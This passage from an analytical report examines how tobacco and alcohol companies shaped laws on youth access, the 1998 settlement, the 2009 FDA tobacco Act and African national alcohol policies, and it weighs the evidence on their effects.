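Some towns had shown that enforcement could work. In 1989 Woodridge, Illinois, began to license tobacco retailers, send in minors under police supervision to try to buy cigarettes, and penalise shops that sold to them. Within a year and a half, the share of attempts that ended in a sale fell from 70 percent to under 5 percent. Neighbouring towns copied the scheme. The federal health department also published a model law for states that required licences, set rising penalties and a minimum age of 19, and banned vending machines.

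Such local laws were a problem for the industry because it could lobby 50 state legislatures more easily than thousands of town councils. The Tobacco Institute paid convenience-store groups to report proposed local ordinances, and "It's the Law" gave it a reason to stay in touch with shops. Friendly state legislators then introduced bills that banned sales to minors, often repeating existing law. A preemption clause in the same bill cancelled any stricter local rules and prevented new ones. A legislator who objected to the clause had to vote against a bill that appeared to protect children.

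A food industry newsletter reported that the Tobacco Institute was circulating a model bill, which would explain why bills in several states were so similar. The U.S. Surgeon General's report describes a review that found five recurring clauses in industry-supported bills from 12 states. The table applies them to a programme like Woodridge's.

| Clause in industry-supported bills | Effect on a programme like Woodridge's |
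|---|---|
| No town may pass a stricter law than the state's | The town loses its own licences and penalties |
| A single state agency enforces the law, sometimes the agriculture department | Local police can no longer act |
| Prosecutors must prove that the shop intended to sell to a minor | A clerk can say the customer looked 18 |
| Only law enforcement officers may run test purchases | Health officials, campaigners and reporters cannot check shops |
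| Minors may not buy tobacco | Young people who help with test purchases break the law themselves |

A youth-access bill could also limit other smoking regulation. In 1995 Ohio's legislature considered the Comprehensive Smoking Regulation and Prevention of Youth Access to Tobacco Act, which would have stopped local health boards from making workplaces and restaurants smoke-free. Associations of grocers, convenience stores and petrol retailers publicly supported it, and several of them had already endorsed Philip Morris's version of "It's the Law". Philip Morris drafted letters and telephone scripts for shopkeepers to use in lobbying their legislators, while the tobacco companies kept out of public view. The bill failed, but a similar one appeared in 2001, with the state's retail merchants as its main public supporters.

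Preemption spread quickly elsewhere. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025) dates the first state preemption law to 1985 and describes a sharp rise in the 1990s. By 1996, 31 states had preempted local rules on indoor smoking, sales to minors or tobacco marketing. *Preemption in tobacco control* (Siegel and colleagues, 1997) examined state laws and the preemption bills introduced in 1996, and documented the industry's active support for them. The campaign group Corporate Accountability counts seven preemptive laws on indoor smoking from 1986 to 1991 and ten in the next five years. It counts only seven between 1997 and 2008, after health groups had organised against them.

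ChangeLab Solutions (2015), a public health law organisation, counted 24 states that preempted local laws on tobacco sales to minors in 2012, 12 of them fully. Chakraborty and colleagues used a federal database and found that 21 states had preempted such laws at some time between 1999 and 2021, 18 of them for the whole period. The totals probably differ because the researchers counted different clauses.

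Some towns in 11 of the 18 states still passed youth-access laws, but these mostly repeated state law, covered e-cigarettes or penalised young people for buying, using or possessing tobacco. A town that could not raise the minimum age for cigarette sales could sometimes still fine teenagers for possessing cigarettes.

A reasonable argument for a single state law is that it reaches places where no local campaign would have succeeded. Before the national sales age became 21, counties with more poverty and larger Black populations were less likely to have a sales age of 21. But a state can solve that problem with a floor, a minimum standard that towns may exceed. The industry wanted a ceiling, which prevents towns from protecting children with stricter rules.

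### The Synar Amendment

In 1992 Congress tried to make the states enforce their bans by passing the Synar Amendment, which required every state to outlaw tobacco sales to anyone under 18, enforce the law and report the results each year. A state that failed could lose 10 percent of its federal money for alcohol and drug programmes in the first year, rising to 40 percent in the fourth. The penalty was awkward because it punished weak enforcement by cutting money for addiction treatment.

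The amendment left the details to the federal health department, which took until August 1993 to publish draft rules. The Institute of Medicine reported that in the meantime the industry pressed state legislators to pass measures it favoured. Since states now needed a youth-access law, the industry could offer one with preemption, weak limits on vending machines, penalties for minors and a ban on test purchases unless sheriffs supervised them. A state could adopt such a law and appear to be complying with Congress.

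The draft rules required random, unannounced inspections of shops and capped the share of shops that sold to minors, starting at 50 percent in 1994 and falling to 20 percent by 1997. The industry said publicly that it supported enforcing the bans but strongly opposed federal rules that would make states enforce them. The rules also gave states a conflict of interest, since each would run the survey that decided whether it kept its money.

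DiFranza and Dussault (2005), in *The federal initiative to halt the sale of tobacco to children*, checked how 59 states and territories complied. Only 26 states made a good-faith effort every year from 1996 to 2000. The health department slowed progress by not requiring states to penalise shops that broke the law, and no state reached the 20 percent target without penalties. Most states eventually imposed penalties, and by 2002 illegal sales had fallen substantially almost everywhere. The industry's programmes had relied on signs and training, which this evidence suggests were not enough.

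Official figures probably overstate the improvement. The Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Implications of Raising the Minimum Age of Legal Access* (2015) points out that inspectors usually send in non-smokers who have never bought cigarettes. Teenagers who smoke know which clerks will sell to them and how to look older, and studies whose test buyers copied this behaviour found that shops made the sale more often.

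### Did the bans reduce smoking?

Fewer illegal sales do not necessarily mean fewer young smokers. A teenager refused at one shop can try another, ask an older friend to buy, or take cigarettes from a parent. The 2015 committee noted that only about half of underage tobacco users reported getting tobacco from shops.

In 2002 Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz, a prominent critic of the tobacco industry, combined eight studies and found no relationship between how well shops obeyed the law and how many teenagers smoked. Across communities, the correlation between compliance and smoking in the past month was 0.116. It should have been clearly negative if compliance reduced smoking. In five studies that compared towns with and without enforcement or education programmes, smoking was 1.5 percentage points lower in the programme towns, with a confidence interval from 6.0 points lower to 2.9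 points higher. Poor compliance does not obviously explain the lack of a clear effect, since over 82 percent of shops obeyed the law in the programme towns of all four studies that measured it. Fichtenberg and Glantz concluded that anti-smoking groups should abandon the strategy and spend their money elsewhere.

The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination appraised the 2002 review *Youth access interventions do not affect youth smoking* and found several weaknesses. The review searched only one database, did not assess the quality of the studies, and combined programmes that differed considerably. It probably also understated its margin of error. Its results could not rule out a fall of six percentage points in youth smoking, which would have been a large success. Failing to find an effect does not show that there isn't one, so the review's title is too strong.

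Joseph DiFranza had argued since the 1980s that stopping sales would reduce smoking, and his 2009 study supported that view. DiFranza, Savageau and Fletcher (2009), in *Enforcement of underage sales laws as a predictor of daily smoking*, linked a 2003 survey of 16,244 tenth-graders to seven years of state inspection results. For each additional percentage point of compliance by shops, the odds that a student smoked daily were 2 percent lower. Average compliance had risen 10.4 points since 1997, which they translated into a 20.8 percent reduction in the odds. Price rises over the same period accounted for a 47 percent reduction.

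The estimate is imprecise. Compounding the study's confidence interval over the same 10.4 points gives a reduction of about 10 to 35 percent. States with strict inspections may also have discouraged smoking in ways the study did not measure, such as spending on other programmes. The analysis found no effect from the "truth" advertising campaign, although studies designed to test that campaign had found one, so it may have misattributed some of the reduction. Its results do fit the way teenagers get cigarettes. Compliance was linked to daily smoking but not to whether a student had ever tried tobacco, and the students who buy their own cigarettes are mainly daily smokers.

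Local evidence is also divided. In Woodridge, the share of seventh- and eighth-graders who smoked fell from 16 to 5 percent within two years of the ordinance. Years later, 8.1 percent of its high school students smoked regularly, compared with 15.5 percent in nearby towns without active enforcement. But a controlled study by Nancy Rigotti and colleagues found that smoking rose in the communities with enforcement, even though more shops there were obeying the law. DiFranza argues that earlier reviews mixed programmes that made cigarettes harder to buy with programmes that did not. This is a fair objection, but if programmes are sorted afterwards by whether teenagers bought fewer cigarettes, the successful group will include places where teenage smoking was lower for other reasons.

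Strict enforcement of the ban on sales to minors probably reduced daily smoking modestly, and higher prices did more. A ban without enforcement probably did very little. The industry-supported bills kept the ban but removed the local inspections and penalties on which any benefit depended. They offered children almost nothing beyond what they would have had with no new law, and were worse than the federal model law or Woodridge's ordinance.

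### Raising the age to 21

Some states banned sales to anyone under 21 early in the twentieth century but seldom enforced the limit. The modern movement began locally with Needham, Massachusetts, which raised its minimum sales age to 21 in 2005. Campaigners then took the idea to other towns and later to states. In Massachusetts, 230 of the 351 municipalities, with about 90 percent of the population, had raised their minimum age by the time a state law ended their power to do so.

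When the Institute of Medicine's committee reviewed raising the tobacco age in 2015, nobody had systematically evaluated the American laws that did so. The committee relied on evidence from the drinking age of 21, which had reduced drinking and road deaths, and from countries that had raised their tobacco age from a lower starting point. England and Wales raised theirs from 16 to 18 in 2007. Smoking then fell about three times as much among 16- and 17-year-olds as among adults, though it was already declining. Finland raised its age to 18 in 1995 with no immediate effect on smoking. After a 2000 revision required retailers to have a plan for preventing illegal sales, smoking fell among 14- and 16-year-olds. Both cases suggest a higher age can protect young people, and Finland's suggests it may need enforcement.

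By 2019 the higher minimum age also had industry support. Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris, backed it, as did Juul, in which Altria had bought a 35 percent stake in late 2018. Both were under pressure over teenage vaping. Critics objected to other parts of the bills. Dobbs, Chadwick and colleagues (2023), in *Preemption in State Tobacco Minimum Legal Sales Age Laws in the US*, note that Altria supported state bills that expanded preemption, and compare this with the industry's strategy in the 1990s. Critics also objected to penalties on young buyers, which move responsibility away from shops.

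Texas is one of the clearest examples of the bargain. Its old law let towns pass stricter rules than the state's, but the bill that raised the age to 21 removed that provision and barred towns from setting stricter sales ages. Seven states introduced or expanded such bans, known as preemption, when they raised their age, and none removed them. The number of states that expressly preempted local sales-age laws rose from 19 in 2014 to 26 in 2022. Preemption is hard to undo. States that repealed it for indoor smoking took an average of 11 years to do so.

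On 20 December 2019 a federal law raised the national sales age from 18 to 21. By then 19 states had done so, and another 21 followed by October 2022. The federal law's effect is hard to isolate because it applied to every state at once and the pandemic closed schools three months later. Based on evidence from other countries, it probably reduced smoking, by an amount that depends on how seriously states inspect shops.

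This is the tobacco case in which industry support and a protective rule most plausibly coincided. Health campaigners wanted the higher age, and Altria could accept it in exchange for uniform rules and fewer local ones. The company's support may have brought the age limit sooner to states that would have resisted it, which would have benefited teenagers there. But the idea had been spreading without the industry's help, and raising the age did not require preemption. Of the 40 states with a sales age of 21 in 2022, 19 had no express preemption clause.

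Local governments also found a way around some of the clauses. Massachusetts bars its towns from changing the minimum sales age, so the town of Brookline instead banned tobacco sales to anyone born this century, however old they become. In 2023, California and Hawaii were considering the same approach.

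## The 1998 tobacco settlement and the 2009 federal tobacco law

Two national bargains cost cigarette manufacturers more than the state laws on sales to minors did. In 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 states that had sued them, and in 2009 Congress placed tobacco under the FDA through the *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act*. Philip Morris, which sold about half the cigarettes in the country, helped negotiate both. Section 4 of the Act provides that nothing in it shall "establish a precedent with regard to any other industry". That clause may bind judges, but the Act is still the closest precedent for a market leader bargaining over a law presented as protecting children.

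### What the states gained in 1998

Mississippi sued the cigarette companies in 1994, and other states followed, mostly to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. In 1997 the companies agreed to pay $368 billion and accept limited FDA regulation in exchange for protection from some kinds of lawsuit. That deal needed an act of Congress, but in 1998 the Senate considered a stricter bill and failed to pass it. Four states had already settled separately. The companies and the remaining states then signed a smaller deal, the Master Settlement Agreement, which they said needed no federal law. It gave the states about $200 billion but did not include FDA regulation, as Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks* points out.

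The settlement payments have no end date. They came to about $8 billion a year by 2005, according to *Permissive nicotine regulation as a complement to traditional tobacco control*. The companies also gave up billboards, advertisements on public transport, cartoon characters and clothing with cigarette logos, and funded the foundation that ran the "truth" campaign.

The settlement's marketing limits still left companies many ways to promote cigarettes. Anne Landman, a researcher on tobacco documents and a critic of the industry, writes in *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing for FDA Regulation* that the companies moved their money into bar nights and band sponsorship. In 2004 the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids publicised federal figures showing that spending on cigarette marketing had risen 85 percent in the four years after the settlement. Much of the increase paid for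 price discounts, which matter more to teenagers than to adults because teenagers have less money.

The settlement's money for prevention was not secure. McDaniel and Malone (2005) note in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* that the agreement did not require states to spend their share on reducing smoking, and that most did not. They add that the states came to depend on income from cigarette sales. The "truth" foundation, whose campaign attacked cigarette companies, would keep receiving its largest payments after 2003 only if the companies in the settlement still held 99.05 percent of the market. They held less, and the payments stopped.

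Higher cigarette prices probably helped children most. The leading companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack on the day they signed, and teenagers smoke less when cigarettes cost more. The increase also meant that smokers, not shareholders, paid for most of the settlement.

### Escrow laws for companies outside the deal

After the price rise, companies that had not signed the agreement could undercut those that had, so the agreement included a penalty on the states. If the signatories lost more than two percentage points of market share, and an independent economist found that the settlement was a significant cause, their payments to the states would fall by three percent for each point beyond the first two. A loss of eight points would cut the payments by 18 percent. A state could avoid its share of the cut by passing an escrow law, for which the agreement supplied the wording, and enforcing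 it diligently.

Under such a law, a company outside the settlement must deposit money for every cigarette it sells in the state. From 2007 the deposit was about 1.9 cents per cigarette, or 38 cents a pack, before inflation. The money stays in an account for 25 years in case the state sues the company and wins, and then returns to the company. All 46 states passed a version. This was close to co-authorship in the strict sense, except that the law bound the signatories' competitors. Even a company with no part in the industry's past conduct had to set aside roughly what the signatories were paying for their own past conduct.

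The states still had a decent argument for these laws. Without the deposits, cheap cigarettes, which teenagers buy, would have undone much of the price rise. The same clause kept prices up and partly shielded the signatories' market share. Companies outside the settlement still grew from under 1 percent of the market in 1997 to about 8 percent in 2003, partly because a company that sold in only a few states could reclaim most of its deposit. States later closed that loophole.

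Theories about raising rivals' costs need care when applied to the escrow laws, because the signatories' own payments rose with their sales. The deposits mostly removed an advantage that non-signatories would otherwise have had. The deposits entrenched the incumbents compared with a market in which only the signatories paid, but not obviously compared with a cigarette tax that applied to everyone.

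### Why Philip Morris wanted the FDA

In August 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes because they deliver a drug, nicotine, and issued rules to keep them away from children. Philip Morris and other manufacturers sued. In March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against the FDA by five votes to four (Redhead and Burrows 2008, *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*). The Court reasoned that if the FDA had authority over cigarettes, existing law would force it to ban them because it could not find them safe, and that Congress plainly had not meant to ban them.

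By October 1998, Philip Morris was already changing its mind about federal regulation. Roll Call's *How Philip Morris, Tobacco Foes Tied the Knot* (2004) describes a 23-page memo from that month in which Mark Berlind, a company lawyer, made the case for it. He compared cigarettes with guns, alcohol and gambling, which governments regulate without outlawing.

McDaniel and Malone used about 3,000 internal documents to trace what happened next. Philip Morris tested its explanations for supporting FDA regulation on twelve focus groups, which found business motives more believable than moral ones, so executives talked in public about stability and predictability. In March 2001 Steve Parrish, a senior vice president, told the board that regulation would also help the company win acceptance as a normal corporation. In a company poll that month, the share of adults with an unfavourable view of Philip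 Morris fell from 50 to 35 percent when they learned that it supported FDA regulation. Executives also thought regulation was inevitable, and expected better terms from the Republicans who then controlled Congress than from a later Democratic majority.

Lawsuits were also a factor. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) quotes a 1998 company paper proposing that adults accept the inherent risks of smoking and that the government be responsible for keeping them informed. A company could use that arrangement in court, much as cigarette makers had used the official health warnings since the 1960s.

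Rivals thought Philip Morris's real motive was to protect its market share. That makes economic sense, since a ban on advertising helps the brand that everyone already knows, but it is harder to document. The papers McDaniel and Malone found are mostly about the company's image. When the researchers searched, the archive held only 115 Philip Morris documents from 2003 and none from 2004, the year the company reached its deal with health campaigners.

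Philip Morris's law firm wrote several drafts of model legislation, and the company gave members of Congress bill language. When its chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, learned that a senator's draft would repeal a 1965 clause protecting the industry from some state lawsuits, he told the senator's staff that the company would do everything it could to kill the bill. In 2001 Philip Morris backed two narrow bills while trying to hide how much it liked them. A public relations firm working with the company appears to have prepared a packet for the sponsor of one, including draft answers to journalists and a letter to constituents. Company staff welcomed opposition from other cigarette makers because it made the bills look less friendly to tobacco.

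### A secret negotiation

Health groups rejected the 2001 bills, and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids called one of them a sham. Its president, Matthew Myers, had watched a decade of tobacco bills fail. In late 2003 Senator Mike DeWine's office began bringing the campaign and Philip Morris together. Roll Call reports that representatives of the campaign spoke with Philip Morris lobbyists several times and met them at least once, without telling their closest allies. The two organisations were then on opposite sides of the government's racketeering case. Neither wanted to telephone the other, so intermediaries set up the calls.

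Philip Morris agreed to stop opposing the FDA's 1996 rule on marketing and sales to young people. The campaign accepted that only Congress could ban cigarettes or remove all their nicotine. Senators paired the bill with a $10 billion payment to tobacco farmers. The bill passed the Senate in 2004 but did not survive negotiations with the House. Members reintroduced it in 2005 and 2007, and in June 2009 the Senate passed it by 79 votes to 17 and the House by 307 to 97.

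The gap between what Philip Morris first wanted and what it accepted roughly measures its influence. In the table, the company's early position comes from McDaniel and Malone, and the details of the law come from Glantz and colleagues and from *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009), a Congressional Research Service briefing.

| Subject | Philip Morris's position, 2000–2001 | The 2009 Act |
|---|---|---|
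| Health warnings | Text only, on a quarter of the pack | Large warnings with pictures, front and back |
| "Light" and "mild" labels | Keep them | Bans them |
| Changes to cigarettes | None that would make the taste unappealing | Lets the FDA order changes that protect public health |
| Nicotine | Never remove it all | Bars the FDA from removing it all |
| Safer-product claims | Judge them by the benefit to each smoker | Judges them by the effect on the whole population |
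| State rules on advertising | Keep the 1965 preemption clause | Lets states limit where, when and how companies advertise, but not the content |

Philip Morris gave way on most of these points. In *FDA legislation* (2007), Myers argued that the health groups had kept their position and the company had moved. The table supports him, at least on the written text. If the public interest is what health groups were asking for in 2001, the final Act was much closer to it than the company's draft bills were.

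### Rivals and health groups against the deal

Philip Morris's competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". In 2009 R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard together held about 38 percent of the market. Lorillard told CSP Daily News, a convenience-store trade publication, that the law would lock in Philip Morris's market share and stop Lorillard from communicating with its own adult customers. Reynolds's spokeswoman said that in a declining market a company can grow only at another's expense, and that limits on marketing make it harder to persuade smokers to switch. The companies' reasoning is sound, though both had an interest in making the argument. Barker points out in *Thank You for Regulating* (2009) that less advertising might also mean fewer smokers, so Philip Morris could have gained market share but lost sales.

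The dispute among health campaigners was bitter. Myers had more support, with 63 national health organisations and more than 300 state and local ones behind the bill. He argued that campaigners should judge the bill by whether it would save lives and ignore who else supported it, and he pointed out that every other tobacco company opposed it.

Landman argued that measures which benefit Philip Morris are almost bound to harm public health, but this can't be right as a general rule, since the 1998 price rise benefited both. Her evidence about tactics is stronger. A company plan from the mid-1990s proposed to "enhance internal conflicts" among anti-smoking groups and to seek out moderate ones on issues such as youth access. She also lists who had no seat in the talks, including former Surgeons General and the groups with most experience of winning smoke-free laws. The plan shows that Philip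 Morris would have counted the split among campaigners as a gain whether or not the bill passed, but it does not prove that the company caused the split, because campaigners had real reasons to disagree.

Glantz and colleagues, including Eubanks, who had led the government's racketeering case, made the most substantial argument against the deal. They argued that compromises with tobacco companies tend to bring quick gains and long-term losses. The 1965 law that put warnings on cigarette packs also barred state controls on cigarette advertising for more than four decades. The 1970 law that took cigarette advertisements off television also ended the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been obliged to run against them. When campaigners refused to compromise over smoking on aircraft, they won outright. The 2009 bill's terms dated from years when Republicans dominated Washington.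 By 2009 Democrats held the White House and both chambers of Congress, and an appeals court had just upheld the racketeering judgment, but the bill's supporters did not press for better terms.

Opposition also came from the right. Senator Bob Bennett of Utah voted against the bill partly because it contained loopholes for the industry. Tobacco Analysis (2009), a blog by the public health professor Michael Siegel, quotes his view that Philip Morris "should stay out of the process of writing tobacco legislation".

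The main question is whether a stronger bill could have passed in 2009. The Senate margin suggests there was some room for one, since supporters had 19 more votes than they needed to overcome a filibuster. But some senators probably felt free to vote yes because the largest manufacturer backed the bill, and the 1998 bill, which the whole industry fought, had failed. Myers's side had a reasonable case in 2004, but it was weaker by 2009.

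### What became of the main clauses

The 2009 Act ordered the FDA to reissue its 1996 rule, which ended brand sponsorship of sports and concerts, limited free samples and self-service displays, and allowed only black-on-white text ads in magazines with many young readers. Rival companies, though not Philip Morris, sued two months after the President signed the Act, and their *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment and Injunctive Relief* (2009) relied on the right to free speech. Judges upheld most of the rule but struck down the ban on colour ads. They also blocked the Act's first picture warnings in 2012, and a Texas judge blocked the replacements in January 2025. Some of the strongest provisions that health groups won therefore gave children no protection for more than 15 years.

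The 2009 Act banned strawberry, chocolate, clove and other flavours in cigarettes but exempted menthol. Congress's analysts wrote that the exemption was widely seen as a compromise to secure Philip Morris's support. Candy-flavoured cigarettes, including well-known ones made by Reynolds, sold in small numbers, while menthol cigarettes made up more than a quarter of the market. More than three-quarters of Black smokers chose menthols, compared with about a quarter of white smokers, and there was evidence that menthols were harder to give up. Seven former federal health secretaries asked Congress to include menthol in the ban. The exemption also helped Lorillard, which opposed the bill, because its Newport was the leading menthol brand.

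Sponsors answered that the FDA could ban menthol later if the science supported it. An advisory committee concluded in 2011 that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health. The FDA proposed a ban in 2022 and estimated that it would prevent 324,000 to 654,000 deaths over 40 years. The Biden administration delayed the final rule, and the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025. The Act left states in control of sales, and Massachusetts and California have banned the sale of menthol cigarettes. Elsewhere the exemption still benefited Philip Morris 17 years after the Act. If Congress had banned menthol along with strawberry, the ban would have taken effect within months.

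The Act barred the FDA from banning cigarettes, requiring a prescription for them, raising the purchase age above 18 or ordering the removal of all nicotine. Congress raised the age to 21 a decade later. Critics considered the nicotine clause a serious concession, and Myers replied, correctly, that the FDA could still cut nicotine below addictive levels. In January 2025 the FDA proposed a limit of 0.7 milligrams of nicotine per gram of tobacco, compared with about 17 in a typical cigarette, and estimated that the limit would keep about 48 million young people from starting to smoke by 2100. But the proposal came more than 15 years after the Act and allowed two years between a final rule and its enforcement, so no limit applied to any cigarette through 2026.

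The Act's procedures probably contributed to such delays. Before issuing a product standard, the FDA must consider whether manufacturers can technically meet it and whether it would create a black market, and companies can sue over either question. Two manufacturers and a tobacco grower are nonvoting members of the advisory committee. Politics contributed at least as much, since administrations of both parties put the menthol rule aside.

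The 2009 Act let every product on the market on 15 February 2007, the day its sponsors introduced that year's version of the bill, stay on sale without approval. A newer product needs FDA approval unless it is substantially equivalent to an older one. For the first 21 months, a company could start selling a product as soon as it filed a claim of equivalence. Manufacturers filed more than 3,000 claims by the 2011 deadline, and the FDA did not announce its first decisions until 2013.

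The law's 2007 cutoff date had a perverse effect that its drafters may not have foreseen. Marlboro and its competitors, already on sale by then, needed no review. E-cigarettes, which are probably much less harmful than cigarettes to adults who switch, had barely reached the United States in 2007, so almost all of them needed approval once the FDA extended its rules to them in 2016.

### Youth smoking before and after the Act

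Nearly 30 percent of high school students smoked 25 years before the 2024 federal survey, according to Daily Sabah. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *National Survey Shows Long-Term Drop in Youth Tobacco Use* (2026) puts the figure for 2025 at 1.8 percent. Few public health campaigns can show a fall that large. The timing of the decline gives some indication of how much the Act contributed. For two decades, the CDC's Youth Risk Behavior Survey asked high school students in the same way whether they had smoked in the past 30 days.

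| Period | At the start | At the end | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2009, settlement to Act | 36.4% | 19.5% | 5% |
| 2009–2013, after the Act | 19.5% | 15.7% | 5% |
| 2013–2019 | 15.7% | 6.0% | 15% |

Teenage smoking fell no faster in the four years after the 2009 Act than in the twelve before it. Some of the fall in those four years was also due to a tax increase, because Congress had raised the federal cigarette tax by 62 cents a pack in April 2009, two months before the Act, to pay for children's health insurance. Smoking fell steeply after 2013, when teenagers took up e-cigarettes. Vaping among high school students rose from 1.5 percent in 2011 to 27.5 percent in 2019, and some of those students would otherwise have smoked. Others may have moved from vaping to smoking, but too few to reverse the trend.

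Substitution can't be the whole explanation either. By 2025 vaping had fallen to 7.1 percent of high school students, according to the FDA's *Results from the Annual National Youth Tobacco Survey (NYTS)* (2026), but smoking had not risen to replace it. By then the minimum age to buy tobacco was 21, cigarettes cost more, and fewer teenagers had friends or parents who smoked.

The Act fairly clearly contributed to the later decline through The Real Cost, a youth campaign that the FDA has funded since 2014 with some of the fees the Act charges manufacturers. Farrelly and colleagues linked the campaign to lower odds of starting to smoke, and it would probably not exist without the Act. The bans on sponsorship and free samples may also have helped a little, and the power to regulate e-cigarettes may have limited some products that teenagers liked. Compared with having no federal law, the Act probably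 prevented some smoking, though less than prices and vaping did.

The figures showing a decline in smoking also exclude other nicotine products. In the 2025 survey, 5.2 percent of middle and high school students used e-cigarettes and 1.7 percent used nicotine pouches, small sachets placed under the lip. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids reports that in a separate survey of older teenagers, 15.7 percent of final-year students vaped, and pouch use in that group rose from 1.4 to 4.4 percent between 2023 and 2025.

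### Market shares and new products

Philip Morris did not gain the monopoly that Lorillard feared. Its parent, Altria, had about half the cigarette market in 2009 and about 46 percent in 2024. Reynolds bought Lorillard in 2015 and sold several brands to Imperial, a British company, to satisfy competition officials. In August 2009, *Big Tobacco Could See Big Benefits in FDA Regulations* reported that some experts expected the law to force out small manufacturers, but there is little sign of this in the market shares. Three companies held about 88 percent of the market when the Act passed, and three still hold well over four-fifths.

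Stable market shares are valuable even to a company whose product is in decline. Altria's yearly operating profit from smoked tobacco, not adjusted for inflation, roughly doubled between 2009 and 2024 because it raised prices, although it sold far fewer cigarettes. Raising prices is easier when no new brand can enter cheaply. The Act must have helped, since a newcomer cannot launch a cigarette unlike any sold in 2007 without persuading the FDA that it would be good for public health. But the 1998 advertising limits, the escrow laws and the loyalty of older smokers had all protected the leading brands before the Act, and no one has convincingly separated these effects.

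The effect on e-cigarettes is easier to see. By July 2025 the FDA had authorised 39 e-cigarette products out of the millions submitted, all belonging to Reynolds, Altria, Japan Tobacco or Juul. It refused applications en masse from small American vaping firms, many of which could not afford the studies. We would expect this pattern when fixed costs are high. Altria benefited by buying NJOY, one of the few companies with authorised products, in 2023.

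However, enforcement did not keep unauthorised products off the market. Of the five brands that young vapers named most often in the 2025 survey, only Vuse, which Reynolds makes, had any FDA authorisation. It came fifth, with 15.9 percent, while Geek Bar, a disposable brand from China, came first with 64.1 percent. Much of the youth market had gone to companies that avoided the burden of the approval rules by not obeying them. In 2026 the FDA authorised several fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes and announced that it would let some products stay on sale without full review. In November the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids asked Congress to investigate why the administration had allowed Geek Bar into the country.

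## Alcohol: national policies drafted by a brewer, school lessons and advertising codes

The alcohol and tobacco industries have shared owners as well as methods. Philip Morris owned Miller Brewing from 1970 to 2002, and *Using information to shape perception* (McCambridge, Garry and colleagues, 2022) uses the cigarette maker's released papers to trace how Miller's corporate affairs work developed in that period. When South African Breweries bought Miller, Philip Morris took a large stake in the combined company, SABMiller. Within a few years SABMiller was helping African governments write their national alcohol policies. American cigarette companies had mostly supplied model bills and clauses, but SABMiller seems to have supplied entire policies.

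### Four drafts with nearly the same text

Bakke and Endal (2010), in *Alcohol policies out of context*, compared draft national alcohol policies from Lesotho, Malawi, Uganda and Botswana. Both worked for FORUT, a Norwegian development organisation that campaigns for stricter alcohol policies, so they were not neutral. They got the drafts from non-governmental organisations that had attended the official consultations. They read Malawi's draft first, suspected that the alcohol industry had written it, and then noticed how closely the others resembled it. The brewer SABMiller listed brewing operations in all four countries in evidence to a British parliamentary committee.

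The Lesotho draft was 35 pages and the Malawi draft 38. Bakke and Endal compared them electronically, counting each insertion, deletion, substitution or moved paragraph as one change, and found 108 changes, about three a page. Of these, 47 replaced the country's name or other national details, 23 were small changes of wording, 12 moved a passage and only 26 altered the meaning. They compared the other two drafts by hand and found Botswana's very similar. Uganda's shared many paragraphs but had a different structure, probably because the country's parliament had started the process and the industry joined later.

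The file properties of the Lesotho and Malawi drafts listed the author as "mramsay" and the company as SABMiller Africa Asia. Mitch Ramsay, SABMiller's policy manager for Africa, reportedly ran the consultation workshops with Keith Evans, a South Australian health official. Evans also consulted for the International Center for Alcohol Policies, which the largest drinks companies funded.

Both men replied to the researchers. Ramsay said that people at the workshops had invited him to write up their proposals in the local policy format, and that they had discussed population-wide measures at length. Evans said he had acted as an independent facilitator at the governments' request, and had told each workshop that he represented neither the Australian authorities nor the drinks industry. However, Ramsay confirmed that SABMiller had enabled Evans to take part.

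Ramsay's account would explain why his name was on the files, but not why workshops in two countries, with different participants, would produce the same paragraphs. A common template is much more likely. The evidence for the other two drafts is weaker because their files did not name an author, though Uganda's acknowledged support from the industry-funded centre. SABMiller acknowledged its involvement in its 2008 annual report, where it said it was working with African governments on alcohol policies and presented Lesotho's adoption of one in October 2007 as a result.

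The drafts described broad consultation. In the two that listed participants, about 40 percent of those listed came from the industry and fewer than 20 percent from non-governmental organisations.

### What the drafts left out

Researchers working with the World Health Organization (WHO) had already identified the measures that best reduce harm from alcohol, including higher taxes, limits on where and when shops can sell it, a minimum purchase age and random roadside breath tests. The African drafts included only a few of these and emphasised public education and personal responsibility instead. On drink-driving, they proposed treatment for offenders and a review of the legal blood alcohol limit, but no random testing. They did not address alcohol's links with HIV, violence against women or children's rights.

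Three of the drafts committed the government to self-regulation by the industry as "the most suitable way to manage marketing and promotions". This would have affected children most. In a 2003 survey, about 77 percent of Malawians did not drink, so brewers there had far more potential customers than actual ones, and many of the potential customers were young. Under the draft, brewers would have set their own rules for advertising to them. All four drafts also reserved seats for the industry on a national council that would monitor the policy and review it every four or five years.

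Bakke and Endal found no reference to any specific existing alcohol law in most of the drafts. The exception was Uganda's, which called for a review of the Enguli Act, a law on home-distilled spirits. These spirits can be dangerous, and the health ministry had its own reasons to worry about them. They also compete with bottled beer, and Stigler's theory predicts that a brewer would support action against a substitute.

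Kenya's policy reflected the independent evidence more closely, although the industry also helped to develop it. Bakke and Endal do not explain the difference. A government that writes the first draft itself may be better able to reject an industry's suggestions, but one case is not enough to establish that.

### What the four countries did next

According to Sæther's *National Alcohol Policy Alliance formed in Lesotho*, Lesotho adopted the industry's version but never implemented it. The government later withdrew it. Mphonyane Mofokeng, the head of a local campaign group, told Nonyane (2023, *Push for adoption of alcohol policy*) that the 2007 policy was neither evidence-based nor focused on health. The health ministry began work on a replacement in 2012, but it was still a draft in late 2023. Mofokeng blamed the delay on changes of government, each of which restarted the process. Lesotho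 introduced a 15 percent levy on alcohol in March 2023 but halved it that October after traders protested.

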